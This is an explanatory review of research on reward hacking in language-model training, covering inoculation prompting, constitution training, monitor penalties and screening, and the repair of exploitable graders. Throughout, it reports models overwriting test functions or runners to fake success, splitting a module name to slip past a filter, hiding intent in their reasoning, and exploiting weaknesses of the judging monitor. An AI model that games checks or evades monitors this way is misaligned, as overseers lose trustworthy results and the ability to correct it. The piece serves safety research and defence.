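If the meaning of a hack affects what a model learns from it, developers may be able to limit the damage by changing that meaning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as a request for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They removed the request when they used the model. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the intended skill.

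An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of attempts, and training continues until it hacks in 95%. Training has to raise the odds of hacking from 1:49 to 19:1, a factor of 931. If permission in the prompt makes the model hack in 60% of attempts from the start, the odds only have to rise from 1.5:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 12.7. If the odds without permission rise by the same factor, the model will hack in about 21% of attempts once the developer removes the permission. If permission had raised the initial rate to 90%, the final rate without it would be only about 4%. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts with a stronger initial effect gave better protection.

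Anthropic used the method for a different purpose, to stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour. Its models still hacked during training, but those given permission to hack showed much less misalignment. Strict warnings against hacking increased misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission doesn't learn to associate hacking with breaking rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses such prompts when training Claude, as a precaution against hacks it fails to detect.

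Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit. Their models that were given permission to hack did so, but had misalignment scores similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues ran each of six prompts once and got less clear results, with some of their highest rates of misbehaviour coming from runs with inoculation prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by strictly forbidding their models to hack. Hacking fell briefly, then rose again, and no wider misalignment followed.

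Inoculation can also hide misalignment that appears when the training prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own attempts. But these experiments used fine-tuning, so they show a risk for reinforcement learning but don't measure its size.

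### Preparing the model beforehand

A developer who can't control later training might try to teach the model in advance that hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model's answers then favored hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were higher than those of models trained without the documents, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five. Training the model to endorse hacking evidently did not have the same effect as permitting hacking in the prompt.

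Teaching a model to disapprove of cheating does not always stop it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of a small OpenAI model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded both the original model and the constitution-trained models for hacking programming tasks. The original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking.

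Some of the earlier training survived, since these models still cheated less than the original on written tasks that did not resemble the programming ones. But Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught a smaller share of their programming hacks. In a separate experiment that rewarded harmful answers, the models with a constitution reasoned that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

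### Penalties, screening and a fallible monitor

*Steering RL Training* compares several interventions on Qwen3-4B, a small model that hardly ever cheated before training. The model was given programming problems and told that a function called run_tests() would check its answers, but it could replace this function with its own version. It discovered this in every run without an intervention, after about 80 to 100 training steps, and ended up hacking in about 79% of test attempts.

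The experiment compared inoculation with two uses of a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A penalty subtracts reward from a flagged attempt, while screening removes the attempt from training. With perfect labels, hacking stayed at about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. The models also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, though it is unclear why.

Screening probably fell slightly short because some attempts solved the problem and also replaced the test function. These didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and kept reinforcing the replacement of the function.

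A Claude model used as a judge during training caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, but it also flagged many harmless attempts, so it classified only about half of all attempts correctly. Penalties based on its judgements still reduced hacking, but the model being trained learned less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed to stop hacking in two of three runs.

Training can strengthen hacking even when a monitor catches most hacks. Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 1, the monitor catches 90% of hacks, and each flagged attempt has 1 subtracted from its reward. A hack then earns 0.1 on average. If most honest attempts fail and the average reward for all attempts is 0.05, hacking still earns more than average, so training reinforces it. A penalty of 2 would lower the average for a hack to −0.8, but it would also take more reward from any honest solution the monitor flagged.

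Accuracy alone did not predict how much hacking remained. A probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, was right only about 80% of the time but prevented hacking completely when combined with penalties. With labels artificially made 90% accurate, the average hacking rate was 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%, so the average of three runs may not match any of them.

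Inoculation prompts gave only modest protection in this experiment, and the results varied widely between runs. The prompt that best limited hacking also reduced programming skill the most. The experiment measured whether the model kept hacking without the prompt, not whether it became misaligned in other ways, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's findings.

In some runs, the model may also have learned to exploit the monitor. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs that ended in hacking. In one of them, the model's answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. In another, misleading comments became more common in the code. There were too few such runs to establish the cause. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used a similar programming task and added medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery.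 It also warns about imperfect monitors and differences between runs.

### Does closing the loophole work?

The most direct remedy is to repair the task. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time when they later had the opportunity, compared with 79% for those trained with it. Jose and Stastny also found less misalignment in models trained on a repaired version of their tasks. These results suggest that developers can prevent the problem by fixing their graders, provided they know about the faults.

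The faults can be common even in serious training projects. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which models copied exposed solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of programming tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files. They also tightened a grader that had barely penalised invalid commands and had contributed to repeated collapses in reward. Training then stayed stable for 100 steps.

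Other cases suggest that blocking one way of cheating only leads models to look for another. MIRI reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Yudelson and Ivanov built tasks with tests that a model could not overwrite, expecting it to have to study each task before it could cheat. One model instead replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The other wrote "importlib", the name of a Python module, in two pieces to get past a filter meant to prevent hacks.

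Training against a monitor can produce hacks that are harder to see. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recounts an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini first cheated openly, then hid its intentions in its reasoning as the pressure increased. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes toy tasks adjusted so that penalties failed to suppress undetected hacks. The result is therefore not evidence of how often this happens.

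Both views can be right about the same repair, because closing one loophole can reduce total hacking while making a subtler hack more common. Suppose a model at first solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of attempts, uses an obvious hack in 3% and a subtle one in 0.1%. If all three earn the same reward and training preserves their ratios, as in Shang and colleagues' simplified setting, the model ends up using the obvious hack about 73% of the time and the subtle one about 2%. If the developer closes the obvious loophole, total hacking falls from about 76% to 9%, but the subtle hack accounts for all of it and is nearly four times as common as before.

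Closing the loophole does not help when the task is impossible. There is no honest solution to reward, so once the obvious hack stops working, training can only strengthen the subtle one. This is a strong reason to remove impossible tasks as well as loopholes, although removing them has not been tested as directly. Hidden tests also help, because a program that recognises only the visible inputs no longer earns the reward. They do not stop a model that can read the stored answers or alter the grader.

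Qi and colleagues expect hacks to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend searching environments for faults, monitoring training and using inoculation to limit the harm from the hacks that remain.
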